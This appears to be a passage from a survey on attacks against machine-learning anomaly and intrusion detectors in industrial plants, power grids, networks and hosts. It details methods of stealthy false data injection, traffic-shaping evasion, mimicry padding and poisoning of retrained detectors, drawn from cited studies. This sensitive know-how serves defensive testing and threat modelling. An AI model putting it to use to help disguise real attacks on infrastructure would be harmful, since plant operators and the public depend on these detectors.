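Chebolu and colleagues calculated margins for the recordings from the 17-channel hydraulic rig. The four tasks were to predict the condition of the cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. Their main detector checks eight feature combinations that hardly vary in normal operation. It flagged 82.8% of random changes to a single channel, but in an audit of sets of one to four channels, it was blind to first order for 64.7% of the task and channel-set pairs.

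These two figures are for different attackers. Each random change affected one channel, while most sets in the audit contained three or four channels, so part of the gap may come from the number of channels.

As with the grid, how often the detector is blind depends on the number of checks. With four or fewer checks, it was blind for at least 98.9% of the pairs. The attacker has six controls, a gain and a bias for each of three channels, and four checks cannot constrain them all. When the detector used all 85 features, it was not completely blind for any pair.

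A margin above zero can still be tiny. With the same detector and the same two channels, one temperature and one vibration, the margin was about 0.00017 for the cooler task and 0.00000037 for the accumulator task. The least visible attack shifted the cooler prediction by 0.0008 standardised units and the accumulator prediction by 0.13.

### Using the margin to decide what to check first

To test whether the margin finds real failures, Chebolu and colleagues ranked 680 cases kept out of development. Each case combined a set of channels, a task and one moment when the prediction was correct and no alarm sounded. In 94 of these cases, actual attacks on the full system produced a failure, meaning a falsely reassuring prediction without an alarm. The table gives the median number of failures found over five splits of the data.

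| Order of checking | 10 checks | 25 checks | 50 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| Closest to the alarm threshold | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Largest task gradient | 4 | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| Smallest margin | 4 | 9 | 13 | 15 |

The margin clearly beat random order and the ranking by distance from the threshold. It did about as well as the task gradient, which is the length of u and ignores the detector. After ten checks, the estimated difference between the two methods was 0.6 failures, with an interval from 0 to 1.8. A team that only wants a list of channels to check could use the gradient and skip the extra work. The margin is more useful for explaining a failure, because it identifies the combination of readings that the detector barely monitors.

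Ranking matters most when each check takes a lot of time or money. The margin takes about 85 microseconds to compute and one numerical attack takes 5.9 milliseconds, so a computer could run one attack on each of the 680 cases in about four seconds. A large plant has far more sets of channels than this, and checks that need an engineer on site cost much more.

The margin can also guide the choice of which checks to add, since adding an independent check can never lower it. In a study of crop yields with five data sources, a linear detector had harmful blind spots for six of the 31 possible sets of sources. A direct check on fertiliser data reduced the six to two, and a further check on acreage data removed those two. Adding checks to a learned detector is comparable to protecting enough meters on the grid.

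### Neural detectors and surrogate models

Chebolu and colleagues repeated the audit with two neural detectors, GDN (which uses a graph of the relationships between sensors) and TranAD (which uses a transformer). Neither had an exact blind spot to first order. Their margins ranged from 0.0029 to 1,138 for GDN and from 0.010 to 3,112 for TranAD. Attacks along the least visible harmful direction exposed between 24 and 39 vulnerable combinations of channels and task in each split. On one split, attacks designed only to avoid the detector exposed 12 such combinations for GDN and 19 for TranAD.

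Lower margins were associated with more undetected harm on all four splits, but the rank correlations ranged only from −0.23 to −0.68, so the margin is a rough guide for neural detectors. Both detectors decide whether to raise an alarm from the highest score in a cycle. That score doesn't vary smoothly with the readings, so the theory behind the formula doesn't fully apply.

An attacker who doesn't have the real models can train surrogates. In tests on 60 pairs of hydraulic channels, an attacker with white-box knowledge caused a median harm of 0.155 standardised units. Attackers who trained surrogates of the same design, some with only 10% of the data, caused between 0.058 and 0.156, and an attacker using a surrogate of a different design caused 0.089. Keeping the models secret would therefore have reduced the harm by between nothing and about two thirds. According to the linear estimate,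 the attacks added almost nothing to the real detector's residual, but the tests did not count actual alarms.

### What a low margin does not prove

The margin describes very small changes around one operating point. In the crop study it was accurate at that scale. For a harm of 0.01 units, the true residual per unit of harm differed from the margin by a median of 5.1%. The margin can be inaccurate for larger changes. It is also a poor predictor of the damage in a different operating state. When Chebolu and colleagues pooled all the operating states and attacks on the hydraulic rig, the rank correlation between margin and harm was −0.075.

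A low margin doesn't prove that an attack is feasible either. The least visible direction may require impractically large changes to the readings. On the hydraulic rig, one unit of harm typically needed a change of size 11.4, but the audit allowed at most 0.5, which by the linear estimate is enough for only about 0.04 units of harm. The margin also doesn't account for how close the score already is to the threshold. A low margin should therefore be tested with a real attack on the complete system, and a report should count only the attacks that succeed.

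### Attacks without a model of the grid

Two studies from 2026 examine how much less an attacker can know than Liu and colleagues required. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) uses the full, nonlinear alternating-current (AC) equations. The readings that obey these equations form a curved surface in the space of all possible readings. The residual measures the distance from this surface, so an attacker can move the readings along the surface without increasing the residual.

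Their attacker doesn't know the properties of the lines but has 1,440 past sets of readings and knows the general form of the equations. The attacker trains an autoencoder with that form built in. An ordinary autoencoder is less reliable for this purpose, because training it to reproduce real readings doesn't control what it outputs when the attacker shifts its internal code.

The forged readings passed the standard residual test 95.1% of the time, with a threshold meant to pass 95% of normal readings. The rate was 97.0% for an attack ten times smaller and 92.4% for one three times larger. A learned detector that relied on reconstruction error did slightly worse than the standard test at every attack size. In these tests, the attacker could change every reading. The attack was easier to detect with fewer past readings or fewer writable meters, and its success dropped sharply below a certain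 number of writable meters.

*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker further. The simulated 300-bus grid has sensors at 87 buses, and the attacker can read and alter the sensors at 9, 26, 52 or all 87 of these buses. The attacker doesn't know the grid's layout or its detectors, and learns approximate relationships between power and voltage from the compromised sensors' past readings. A generative adversarial network then produces changes that roughly follow these relationships and resemble normal data.

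On average, ten learned detectors missed 84.3% of the attacked hours, and the standard residual test missed 83.5%. The strongest detector, which also checked consistency with the AC equations, missed 73.8%. The ten detectors were classifiers whose training data included labelled examples of this attack, an advantage an anomaly detector wouldn't have.

The errors in estimated demand at individual buses added up to an average of 22.3% of total demand, or about 4.1 gigawatts. Most of these errors cancelled out in the total, which was wrong by only about 30 megawatts on average, so an operator who watched only the total would see almost nothing unusual.

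This attack leaves some traces. The sensors the attacker cannot change still report the true flows nearby, and the residual grows by the part of the attack that no change of state can explain. The learned detectors flagged about 15.7% of attacked hours and 5.4% of normal ones. At those rates, three days of attack would produce about 11 alarms instead of 4, which an operator counting alarms might notice. Islam and colleagues ran the attack offline on a single simulated grid, so they did not test how operators would respond.

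### Detecting an imperfect forgery

An attacker who learns the grid's relationships from noisy data learns them imperfectly, and a detector can look for the resulting errors. In *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use a window of past readings to find combinations of meter readings that normally stay close to zero, such as the first flow plus the second flow minus the total. Their detector raises an alarm when these combinations grow too large. Their attacker aims for small changes in the readings that cause large errors in the estimated state.

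How the data is prepared affects how well this works. Li and colleagues divide each whole set of readings by its overall size, which preserves the relationships in H. Many learned detectors instead rescale each meter's readings separately. If three meters read 10, 5 and 15 and the detector divides the readings by 2, 1 and 3, it receives 5, 5 and 5, and the flows no longer add up to the total. A detector could still learn the rescaled relationship, but that relationship would no longer match the physical one, and the noise would be weighted differently. In the experiments, preserving the relationships in H allowed detection over a wider range of attack sizes and noise levels.

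On grids of 14 to 118 buses, the method detected attacks that other learned detectors missed, but only while the noise stayed near the level of good modern sensors. At about eight times that level, an attacker could shift the estimated state by 5% undetected. The result of Liu, Ning and Reiter still holds, because a change that equals Hc exactly adds nothing to the combinations the method monitors. According to Li and colleagues' analysis, the detectable part of an attack comes from the attacker's error in estimating H, which shrinks as the attacker collects more data.

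Attacks that replace the readings with a neural network's output have a different weakness. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) found in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* that such readings fit the grid's equations too well. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to output the average of the plausible readings, which lacks the random noise that real meters produce.

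The 14-bus grid has 68 readings and 27 unknowns, which leaves 41 independent checks. The standard test adds up the squared residuals, each divided by its meter's error variance, and the total should average about 41 in normal operation. The measured median was 40.2, and the alarm sounded above 56.9. Three kinds of generated attack had medians between 1.9 and 10.0, too low to cause an alarm.

Liu, Wu and Liu therefore added a lower threshold, so that the alarm also sounds when the sum is abnormally small. This two-sided test detected 89% to 99% of the attacks on the 14- and 118-bus grids, with false-alarm rates of about 4%, while the usual one-sided test detected at most 5%. The change requires almost no extra computation, since the control centre already calculates the sum. Standard outlier detectors applied to the same residuals caught at most 6%, because they flag values far from normal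 and these residuals were unusually close to zero. When the meters' noise was correlated or did not follow a normal distribution, the two-sided test detected between 70% and 88%.

The study doesn't consider attackers who know about the lower threshold. Such an attacker could add random noise to the generated readings, or add a calculated change to the live readings instead of replacing them. Suppose the three meters show 10.1, 4.9 and 15.2, which gives a residual norm of 0.12. Replacing them with 12, 5 and 17 reduces the norm to zero, which the lower threshold could catch. Adding 2 to the first flow and the total gives 12.1, 4.9 and 17.2, and the norm is still 0.12. Xiao and Weng's attacker adds changes this way, so the two-sided test would probably find little missing noise, although neither study tested the combination. A site that adopts the test should try it against both generated readings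 and changes added to live ones.

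## Checking that the altered data could exist: network traffic and logs

An attacker who controls the link to SCADA can report almost any pressure. Hiding from a network detector is usually harder, because the detector calculates its own input. It groups the packets of one connection into a flow and computes features such as the packet count and the mean packet size. The attacker can change the packets but cannot directly change the features. Many published tests change the features directly, so some of the reported attacks could never happen.

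### One flow, changed in two ways

Suppose malware sends stolen data out of a network in ten 600-byte packets, each including 40 bytes of headers. Normal flows on this network average about 320 bytes per packet, so the detector raises an alarm.

| Flow | Packets | Total bytes | Duration | Mean packet size | Packets per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6,000 | 2 s | 600 | 5 |
| Mean overwritten in the record | 10 | 6,000 | 2 s | 320 | 5 |
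| Each packet split in two | 20 | 6,400 | 2 s | 320 | 10 |

No traffic could produce the second row, since ten packets averaging 320 bytes add up to 3,200 bytes, not 6,000. In the third row, the malware puts 280 bytes of data and a 40-byte header in each packet. The mean is now normal, but the number of packets and the packet rate have both doubled, and the extra headers add 400 bytes. If the detector also uses the packet rate, it may still raise an alarm.

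Researchers call the first change a feature-space attack and the second a problem-space attack. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example. A tester can increase the duration in a flow record, but an attacker has to rewrite the malware so that it pauses between messages. To change the record itself, the attacker would need control of the feature extractor, which is part of the detection system.

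Checking each feature separately does not establish that the altered data could exist. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) describes an attack that moves malicious flows towards the average benign flow, with corrections to avoid negative byte counts and fractions of a packet. It acknowledges that an attacker might still be unable to produce the corrected flows.

### Four constraints on a real change

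Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints that a real change must satisfy. They tested their ideas on Android malware, but the constraints apply equally well to traffic:

- Available transformations are the things the attacker can add, remove or modify. The malware can split, pad or delay its own packets, but it cannot choose how the receiving server replies.
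- Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does its job. Here, all 5,600 bytes of stolen data must arrive. Pierazzi and colleagues propose checking this with automated tests on the original and the altered version.
- Plausibility means that the result looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives whatever happens to the data before scoring. A proxy that reassembles the stream into full-size packets would undo the split.

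If z is the original traffic and φ is the feature extraction, the detector receives x = φ(z). A feature-space attack looks for a change δ such that x + δ causes no alarm. A real change T to the traffic usually produces something slightly different:

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

The term η contains the side-effect features, which change only because the altered traffic has to be real. In the example, δ lowers the mean from 600 to 320, and η contains the ten extra packets, the 400 extra bytes and the higher rate. Side effects can raise or lower the detector's score. The attacker usually can't calculate them in advance and has to measure them by trying real changes.

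Pierazzi and colleagues also proved that a real evasion can exist only if a feature-space evasion exists within the limits that the real constraints place on the features. The reverse holds if the attacker knows a real transformation for every feature change within those limits, which is rarely true of network traffic. A feature-space test is therefore most informative when an exhaustive search finds no evasion, because then no real traffic within the same limits will evade the detector. If the search does find an evasion, someone still has to produce the traffic to show that the evasion is possible in practice.

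Preprocessing alone can defeat an attack. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) studies an attack on an autoencoder trained only on benign traffic. The attack converts 235 packets into a grey-scale image, changes the bits that encode the time between packets, and converts the image back. The altered images shifted the autoencoder's score while they stayed in memory. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved them as packets and read them again, the scores returned almost to their original malicious values, because a packet file needs timestamps that move forward in whole microseconds. If they had tested only the images, they would have wrongly counted the attack as a successful evasion.

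Traffic that could exist may also be implausible. *PLAA* (2026) builds its attacks from packets so that the traffic could exist, then measures how much packet length, header length and timing differ from the original malicious traffic. On one of these measures, the altered brute-force attacks differed more than the others. A small difference from the original attack doesn't show that the traffic would look normal to an analyst, because the original was itself malicious.

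### What an attacker on the network can reach

Apruzzese and colleagues start with an attacker who already controls one or more computers inside the network and wants to remain unnoticed. They list five "powers" that such an attacker might have, and judge how realistic each one is:

| Power | Their judgement |
|---|---|
| Reading or changing the training data | Unlikely, especially if a vendor trains the detector |
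| Knowing the features | Partial knowledge is realistic, because detectors use similar features and an expert can guess some of them |
| Knowing the trained model | Unlikely, because it runs on a well-protected machine |
| Getting feedback from the detector | Difficult, and usually limited to a few uncertain answers |
| Changing traffic or features | Changing traffic is realistic, and changing features directly is among the least realistic powers |

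The most realistic attacker in their model therefore changes real traffic but has only partial knowledge of the features, no feedback and no access to the training data. These assumptions are reasoned judgements about typical networks, not measurements of what intruders have done, so a site should check each one.

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed attacks published up to March 2021. Of nearly 40 entries in their list, only about five altered the traffic itself. Many of the others assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the features or the model, and early ones relied on KDD99, an already badly outdated dataset. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that few papers described a realistic situation, though more recent ones had begun to limit the number of queries and check that altered samples still worked.

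The realistic attacks still did damage. In one, the attacker knew some of the features and modified raw traffic without feedback, and the detection rate fell from 99.9% to 70%. In another, a program learned by trial and error to add redundant data to the packets of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. It evaded detection almost 80% of the time after a few dozen queries. Apruzzese and colleagues consider the second attack less feasible because it needs feedback, even though it did more damage.

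*Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) reports the same weakness in later work. Several of the papers it reviewed did not explain how their attacks preserved the relationships between features. One of these papers attacked KitNET, an anomaly detector made of several autoencoders, by changing every feature at once.

### Discarding invalid flows

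*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, by Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), measures how many altered flows break the rules of network traffic. They applied seven standard attack methods to a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, an old collection of labelled traffic. They then filtered out flows that had more than one protocol, a service or status flag that did not match the protocol, or a value other than 0 or 1 in a yes-or-no feature. With the worst method, 80.3% of the altered flows were invalid.

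For most methods, the filter lowered the attack's "severity", their measure of its success, by 52% to 99.8%. They also tested the flows on other classifiers. The table shows severity in percent before and after filtering for three methods. PGD changes every feature, JSMA changes only a few, and C&W looks for the smallest change that works.

| Classifier | PGD | JSMA | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 53.8 → 1.7 | 36.3 → 25.6 | 35.8 → 25.6 |
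| Random forest | 48.0 → 4.3 | 41.6 → 4.3 | 39.2 → 31.4 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 38.4 → 0.9 | 35.4 → 44.1 | 35.3 → 25.8 |
| Convolutional network | 54.4 → 0.2 | 23.8 → 10.0 | 8.5 → 1.9 |

After filtering, PGD almost stops working, but the two methods that make smaller or more targeted changes remain effective against some classifiers. JSMA's severity against k-nearest neighbours increased. Filtering can only remove flows, so the increase suggests that severity is a percentage of the flows that remain.

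These results are good evidence that methods borrowed from image recognition produce a lot of impossible traffic, but weaker evidence that the classifiers are safe. Grini and colleagues discarded invalid flows after the attack had finished, while a real attacker would look for valid ones from the start. Their filter also doesn't compare numerical features with each other, so it would accept the flow in the second row of the first table.

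### Repairing them instead

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, corrected the altered flows instead of discarding them. The experiment used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used traffic dataset, and set every detector's threshold to give false alarms on 1% of benign flows. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, mostly those that depend on the attacker's own packets. The server's replies and the protocol fields stayed the same.

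Zaro checked eight exact relationships, such as bytes per second being total bytes divided by duration. Every unaltered flow satisfied all eight. After an attack, 74% to 93% of flows broke a given relationship on average, depending on the method and the size of the changes. Zaro then repeated the attacks, recalculating the dependent features after every step. The table gives the percentage of attack flows still detected under the strongest repeated attack, which could change a typical feature by a factor of about five.

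| Classifier | Relationships ignored | Relationships enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| XGBoost | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| FT-Transformer | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Convolutional network | 18.7 | 20.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Most of the original flows were impossible, yet enforcing the relationships made the attack no weaker. So a large share of invalid flows doesn't prove that a detector is safe, because the attacker may be able to repair them without weakening the attack much. The two studies used different data, models and attacks, but their results probably differ in large part because one discarded invalid flows and the other repaired them.

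Some newer work makes repair part of the attack. In *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) search for a single change they can add to many different flows, and they include the mathematical relationships between features in the search. They describe an earlier scheme that divides features into four groups: those an attacker can't change, those an attacker can change freely, those that must be recalculated from others, and those that are extremely hard to change. A tester can sort features into these groups before running any attack.

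Zaro also ran an exact search for evasions of the two tree-based classifiers, the random forest and XGBoost. The search proved that no evasion existed for at least 99.8% of the attack flows tested, with changes of up to roughly a factor of two in a typical feature. It ignored most of the eight relationships, so it allowed more changes than real traffic would. By the result of Pierazzi and colleagues, the guarantee therefore carries over to real traffic within the same limits. It does not cover larger changes, or changes that make the server reply differently.

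The study included two anomaly detectors trained only on benign traffic. An autoencoder caught 4.6% of unaltered attack flows on average, and an isolation forest, which looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest, caught 10.5%. Under the strongest attack, these figures fell to 2.9% and 0.5%. Because both detectors missed most unaltered attacks, an attacker would have had little reason to disguise them, and whether the altered flows were valid mattered little. Benign traffic contains many odd but harmless flows, so most attacks did not stand out enough to exceed a threshold with 1% false alarms.

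An attacker can also switch to a different kind of attack, and the resulting data could certainly exist because it is real traffic. Zaro removed one attack family at a time from the training data and tested the classifiers on that family. Average detection fell to 76.2% for the random forest and 22.8% for the FT-Transformer, even though both withstood moderate changes to known attacks well.

Testers who don't enforce constraints on the altered data can still report useful results if they describe them accurately. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, let their attack change every feature and called the result a "model-space vulnerability", not evidence that the traffic could exist. They also applied random changes with the same size limit, which showed how much of the effect came from the attack's choice of direction.

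### The phantom-state study

The timing attack by Ennaji and colleagues, introduced earlier, moves packets into neighbouring time windows. The attacker sends no queries and has no recordings of benign traffic, but must guess the detector's window length. This attacker is close to the most realistic one that Apruzzese and colleagues describe. Ennaji and colleagues changed the times of individual packets in recordings and recomputed the features of every window, so the features always matched a set of packets.

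They tested three classifiers on 14 categories of attack from two industrial datasets, using two-second windows. Success means that a classifier no longer flagged a window it had flagged before. With the largest timing changes, of up to one second, the results varied enormously:

- On one dataset, success was at most 1.4% for denial-of-service, distributed denial-of-service, scanning and password attacks.
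- For ransomware on the same dataset, it was about 6% against the tree-based classifiers and 41% against a neural network.
- For slow denial-of-service attacks from many computers on the other dataset, it was between 85% and 96%.

Empty windows explain part of the last result. A slow attack sends few packets, so moving them can leave a window with none. That window produces no record, which counts as an evasion in the success rate, even though the packets are now in another window where the classifier may still flag them.

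The attack was also easier to notice when it was more effective. For one category, 92% of the altered traffic evaded a check for clock drift when the changes were limited to 0.1 seconds, but only 34% did when the limit was one second.

Ennaji and colleagues then checked whether each window's packet count, duration and timing statistics were consistent with one another. On the first dataset, between 2.6% and 15.1% of altered windows failed the check in one category, and between 7.5% and 47.7% in another. Windows altered by editing the features directly failed roughly 44% to 67% of the time. On the second dataset, windows altered by the timing attack sometimes failed at least as often.

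Features computed from packets cannot contradict those packets, so these failures must come from the check rejecting some combinations that are unusual but possible. Anyone who uses a validity check should first run it on unaltered traffic, as Zaro did, to find out how often it rejects valid data.

Recomputing the features doesn't show whether the attacker could have sent a packet earlier than it appears in the recording, because the sender may have been waiting for a reply from another machine. Only sending the traffic again would show this.

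| What the tester changed | What an evasion shows |
|---|---|
| Features, without constraints | The model has a weakness |
| Features, with known relationships enforced | The weakness does not depend on breaking those relationships |
| Packets in a recording, with features recomputed | Those features can occur together |
| Live traffic, with the attack's effect checked | The attack works under the conditions of the test |

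### Adding harmless events on a computer

In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002), Wagner and Soto introduced the term "mimicry attack" for an intrusion disguised as normal behaviour, and used one to defeat a published anomaly detector. Detectors at the time mostly monitored system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system.

Suppose a detector has learned that a program always opens a file, reads it, sends the contents and closes it. It raises an alarm at any pair of consecutive events that wasn't in its training data. An intruder's code sets off the alarm if it opens a file and immediately sends something. If the code first reads a few bytes it doesn't need, every pair matches the training data and there is no alarm. But suppose the intruder also has to delete a file, which this program never does. Any pair that includes the deletion is new,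 so adding other events can't hide it.

An attacker who can only add events can't remove the telltale ones, whereas an attacker concealing a burst pipe replaces the telltale readings. Added events can only change what surrounds the telltale ones or reduce their share of the total, so a detector's vulnerability depends on how it calculates the score. If adding events can never lower the score, as with a count of deleted files, padding cannot help the attacker. Padding can, however, lower an average over all events, like the one in NLLog. Counts also rise when a program is busy but innocent, which can mean more false alarms.

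An attacker who cannot delete an event may still be able to avoid it by using different events to achieve the same purpose. *SoK* (2026), a review of intrusion detection on individual computers, cites an analysis in which small changes to commands evaded many publicly available detection rules. A tester should list the events that the attack needs and check each one for substitutes.

Many newer detectors build a provenance graph, which links processes, files and network connections according to what started, read or wrote what. *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (Goyal, Han and colleagues, 2023) showed that mimicry still worked against these detectors, and traced the problem to choices in the detectors' design. The attacks added harmless structures to the graph so that the neighbourhood of a malicious process resembled that of a benign one.

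Later detectors have made this harder. *ProvAgent* (2026) describes a detector that learns what each kind of process normally does and treats even a harmless event as suspicious if it is unusual for the process performing it. Badly chosen additions therefore make the attack easier to detect. The detector's performance remained stable when its developers tested it on one dataset with the attack code published by Goyal and colleagues. However, that code targeted older detectors, and an attacker who knew about the new one could choose to add only events that are normal for the process. Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban likewise observe that adding frequent benign events works less well against detectors that consider the meaning and order of events.

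Like the log studies described earlier, this assumes that nobody deletes or falsifies the records. For an attacker who can only add events, a fair test keeps every event the attack needs, confirms that the attack still works, and adds harmless events until the score stops falling.

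## Allowing for an attacker who also alters the training data

If operators retrain a detector on data from the running plant and an attacker has lasting write access to that data, the changes the attacker makes to evade detection also poison the training data, even if the attacker never planned this.

Retraining also removes a limit on slow drift. To evade a detector that never changes, an attacker has to keep each false reading within the range the threshold allows. Retraining the detector on those readings shifts the range toward them, so the attacker can go further next time.

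### What to add to the threat model

Suppose the pumping station retrains its detector every Sunday on the last 30 days of data. The threat model then needs four more entries:

| Entry | At the pumping station | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training data the attacker controls | Flow and pressure, from day 15 | How far the attacker can shift the model |
| Who labels or filters the data | Nobody labels them; a script drops moments that caused an alarm | The size of each step |
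| How often retraining happens | Every Sunday | The number of steps |
| How long old data are kept | 30 days | How quickly genuine data disappear |

The share of forged data grows with time. After six days of forging, 20% of the flow and pressure data in the training set are false, and after 30 days all of them are. On a web server, by contrast, other people's requests keep diluting the attacker's.

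The threat model should also distinguish adding data from editing stored data. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, call these "append" and "write" permission. Their attacker can do a lot of damage with append permission alone, even though the detector learns only from data that caused no alarm.

### Dragging the centre of normal data

The centroid detector is simple enough for exact calculations. It computes the mean c of past data and raises an alarm when a new point x is further than a fixed radius r from c, that is, when ‖x − c‖ > r. It updates the mean after each accepted point but does not relearn the radius, because the attacker could then poison that too.

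The attacker wants the detector to accept a target point outside the radius. The best method is to keep adding points exactly on the boundary, in the direction of the target. The detector accepts each one, which moves the mean and the boundary a little closer to the target. Let D be the distance the mean has moved, measured in radii. The attack succeeds when D equals the target's original distance beyond the boundary.

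Nelson and Joseph analysed this attack in 2006 for a detector that never forgets. If it starts with n genuine points, the attacker's i-th point moves the mean by 1/(n + i) radii, because the mean now covers n + i points. Adding up the steps gives

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n), so i ≥ n(eᴰ − 1)

The number of points the attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance. Kloft and Laskov point out that this reassuring result depends on unlimited memory, which defeats the purpose of retraining, because a detector that keeps everything adapts more and more slowly. If the detector keeps only n points and removes the equivalent of one average point for each new one, every step moves the mean by 1/n, and

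D = i/n

The number of points the attacker needs now grows only in proportion to the distance. Dropping a random old point gives the same result on average. Dropping the stored point nearest to the new one preserves variety, but in simulations the mean still moved at a steady rate, and with many features it moved faster than under the averaging rule.

These formulas assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. Suppose instead that the attacker supplies a share ν, and the rest are normal points centred on the original mean. On average, each new point then changes D by

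(ν − (1 − ν)D) / n

The attacker's points push the mean outwards, and the normal points pull it back more strongly the further it has moved. The two effects balance at

D = ν / (1 − ν)

On average, the attacker cannot get beyond this distance, however long the attack lasts. To reach a target at distance D, the attacker needs a share of at least D/(1 + D). The window size n affects how fast the mean moves but not where it stops.

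For example, a centroid detector at another pumping station monitors one pressure sensor. It starts with 1,000 readings, a mean of 50 and a radius of 10. A burst that lowers the pressure to 38 lies 2 units outside the boundary at 40, so D = 0.2. The table gives the number of false readings an attacker with full control needs and the smallest share that would be enough for an attacker with partial control.

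| Pressure to be accepted | D | Readings needed, unlimited memory | Readings needed, window of 1,000 | Smallest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0.2 | 222 | 200 | 17% |
| 35 | 0.5 | 649 | 500 | 33% |
| 20 | 2 | 6,390 | 2,000 | 67% |
| 0 | 4 | 53,599 | 4,000 | 80% |

Unlimited memory makes a big difference for distant targets and almost none for the burst at 38. An attacker who has taken over the sensor controls all of its readings, so the limit on partial control offers no protection in that case.

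The limit has two other weak points. It assumes that the detector accepts every normal point, but once the boundary has moved, some normal readings fall outside it and stop pulling the mean back. Kloft and Laskov therefore suggest halting updates when the false-alarm rate exceeds a cap α, which changes the limit to

D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν = 10% and α = 0.5%, the limit rises only from 0.111 to 0.117. The assumption that normal data keep their original mean is harder to correct for, because operators retrain when that mean moves. If it moves towards the target, the attacker needs a smaller share of the training data.

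### The test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the formulas on ten days of recorded requests to a research institute's web server and on 20 kinds of real exploit. The detector compared requests by the three-byte sequences they contained, and its radius gave false alarms on 0.1% of normal requests.

In one experiment, the detector kept a window of 250 requests and dropped the nearest old request whenever it added a new one. The attacker supplied all the new data and built the poisoned requests by joining pieces of normal ones. Replacing between 2% and 35% of the window, or roughly 5 to 88 requests, was enough to get an exploit accepted.

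In another, with 1,000 stored requests, the exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary. According to the formula, an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. Simulated attacks closely matched these figures. For the most distant exploit, where the formula gives 15.2%, the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

All of these exploits were close to the boundary, so unlimited memory would hardly have helped the defender. For the most distant exploit, an attacker with full control would have needed about 196 poisoned requests instead of 179.

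Kloft and Laskov argue that generating so much traffic could take very large resources on a busy site. It would have taken few on the site they recorded, which received about 14,500 requests a day. An attacker there would have had to send about 840 requests a day to make up 5.5% of the traffic, and about 2,600, or one every 33 seconds, to make up 15.2%. A site's operator should therefore convert the share into a number of requests before relying on it.

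### Poisoning neural detectors in industrial plants

A neural network has no simple centre for an attacker to shift, so *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) measures the effect of poisoning by experiment. The attacker controls one sensor, has white-box knowledge of an autoencoder, and sends the same false values to the PLC and the detector. The detector retrains only on data that raised no alarm. The attacker wants the detector to accept a specific later attack, such as a falsely low tank level reading that makes the tank overflow, without raising false alarms on normal data.

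They tried two methods:

- Interpolation starts from normal readings and moves them halfway towards the readings of the planned attack. If this would cause an alarm, the attacker takes a smaller step. Otherwise the detector retrains on the result and the attacker repeats the process from there.
- The back-gradient method runs the training steps in reverse to calculate how changing the poison would change the trained network, and so its error on the planned attack. It then adjusts the poison to reduce that error.

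The tests on SWaT paired seven attacks with autoencoders that reconstruct 2, 10, 20 or 30 consecutive readings at a time, for 28 combinations. Interpolation succeeded in 25 of them, using 1 to 39 poisoned samples, and the back-gradient method succeeded in 20, using 1 to 21 samples. On BATADAL and WADI, interpolation needed one to eight poisoned samples where it worked, but it failed on WADI with the longest sequences.

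Each sample in these counts is a whole stretch of readings, long enough to follow the signal's normal cycle, so an attack that needs only 39 samples can still take a long time. In tests on artificial signals, the attacker often had to add several times as much data as the original training set contained.

The detectors were also easier to poison than they needed to be. Most tests used a threshold of 0.2, although Kravchik and colleagues found that 0.05 caused no false alarms on SWaT. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 made poisoning harder. At that setting, both methods failed on an attack that gradually lowers the reported tank level, except when the autoencoder used sequences of only two readings. Longer sequences generally forced the attacker to use more poison, while reducing the detector's F1 score by only about 2% to 3%. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged moments that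 are truly anomalous, and its maximum is 1.)

Running two detectors with different sequence lengths slowed the attack without stopping it. On artificial signals, the attacker needed 62 samples to poison both, compared with 8 for one alone and 5 for the other. Poison calculated for the autoencoder failed against a convolutional network in all 70 configurations tested. But it lowered both networks' residuals by similar amounts, so a site shouldn't assume that a different architecture is immune.

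Kravchik and colleagues also attacked a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant, because recorded data cannot show how a plant reacts to poisoned readings. The simulated plant's controllers responded to each false reading, which changed other signals and could shut the plant down too early. The attacker therefore needed one extra model to predict the plant's response and another to predict shutdowns. With these, 4 to 11 samples were enough for all four planned attacks. For three of them, the number of alerts fell from between 73 and 276 to zero. For the fourth, it fell from 349 to 71, and the remaining alerts came just before the shutdown, too late to be useful. An attacker without such detailed knowledge of the plant would have found this much harder.

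### Attack data left in the archive by accident

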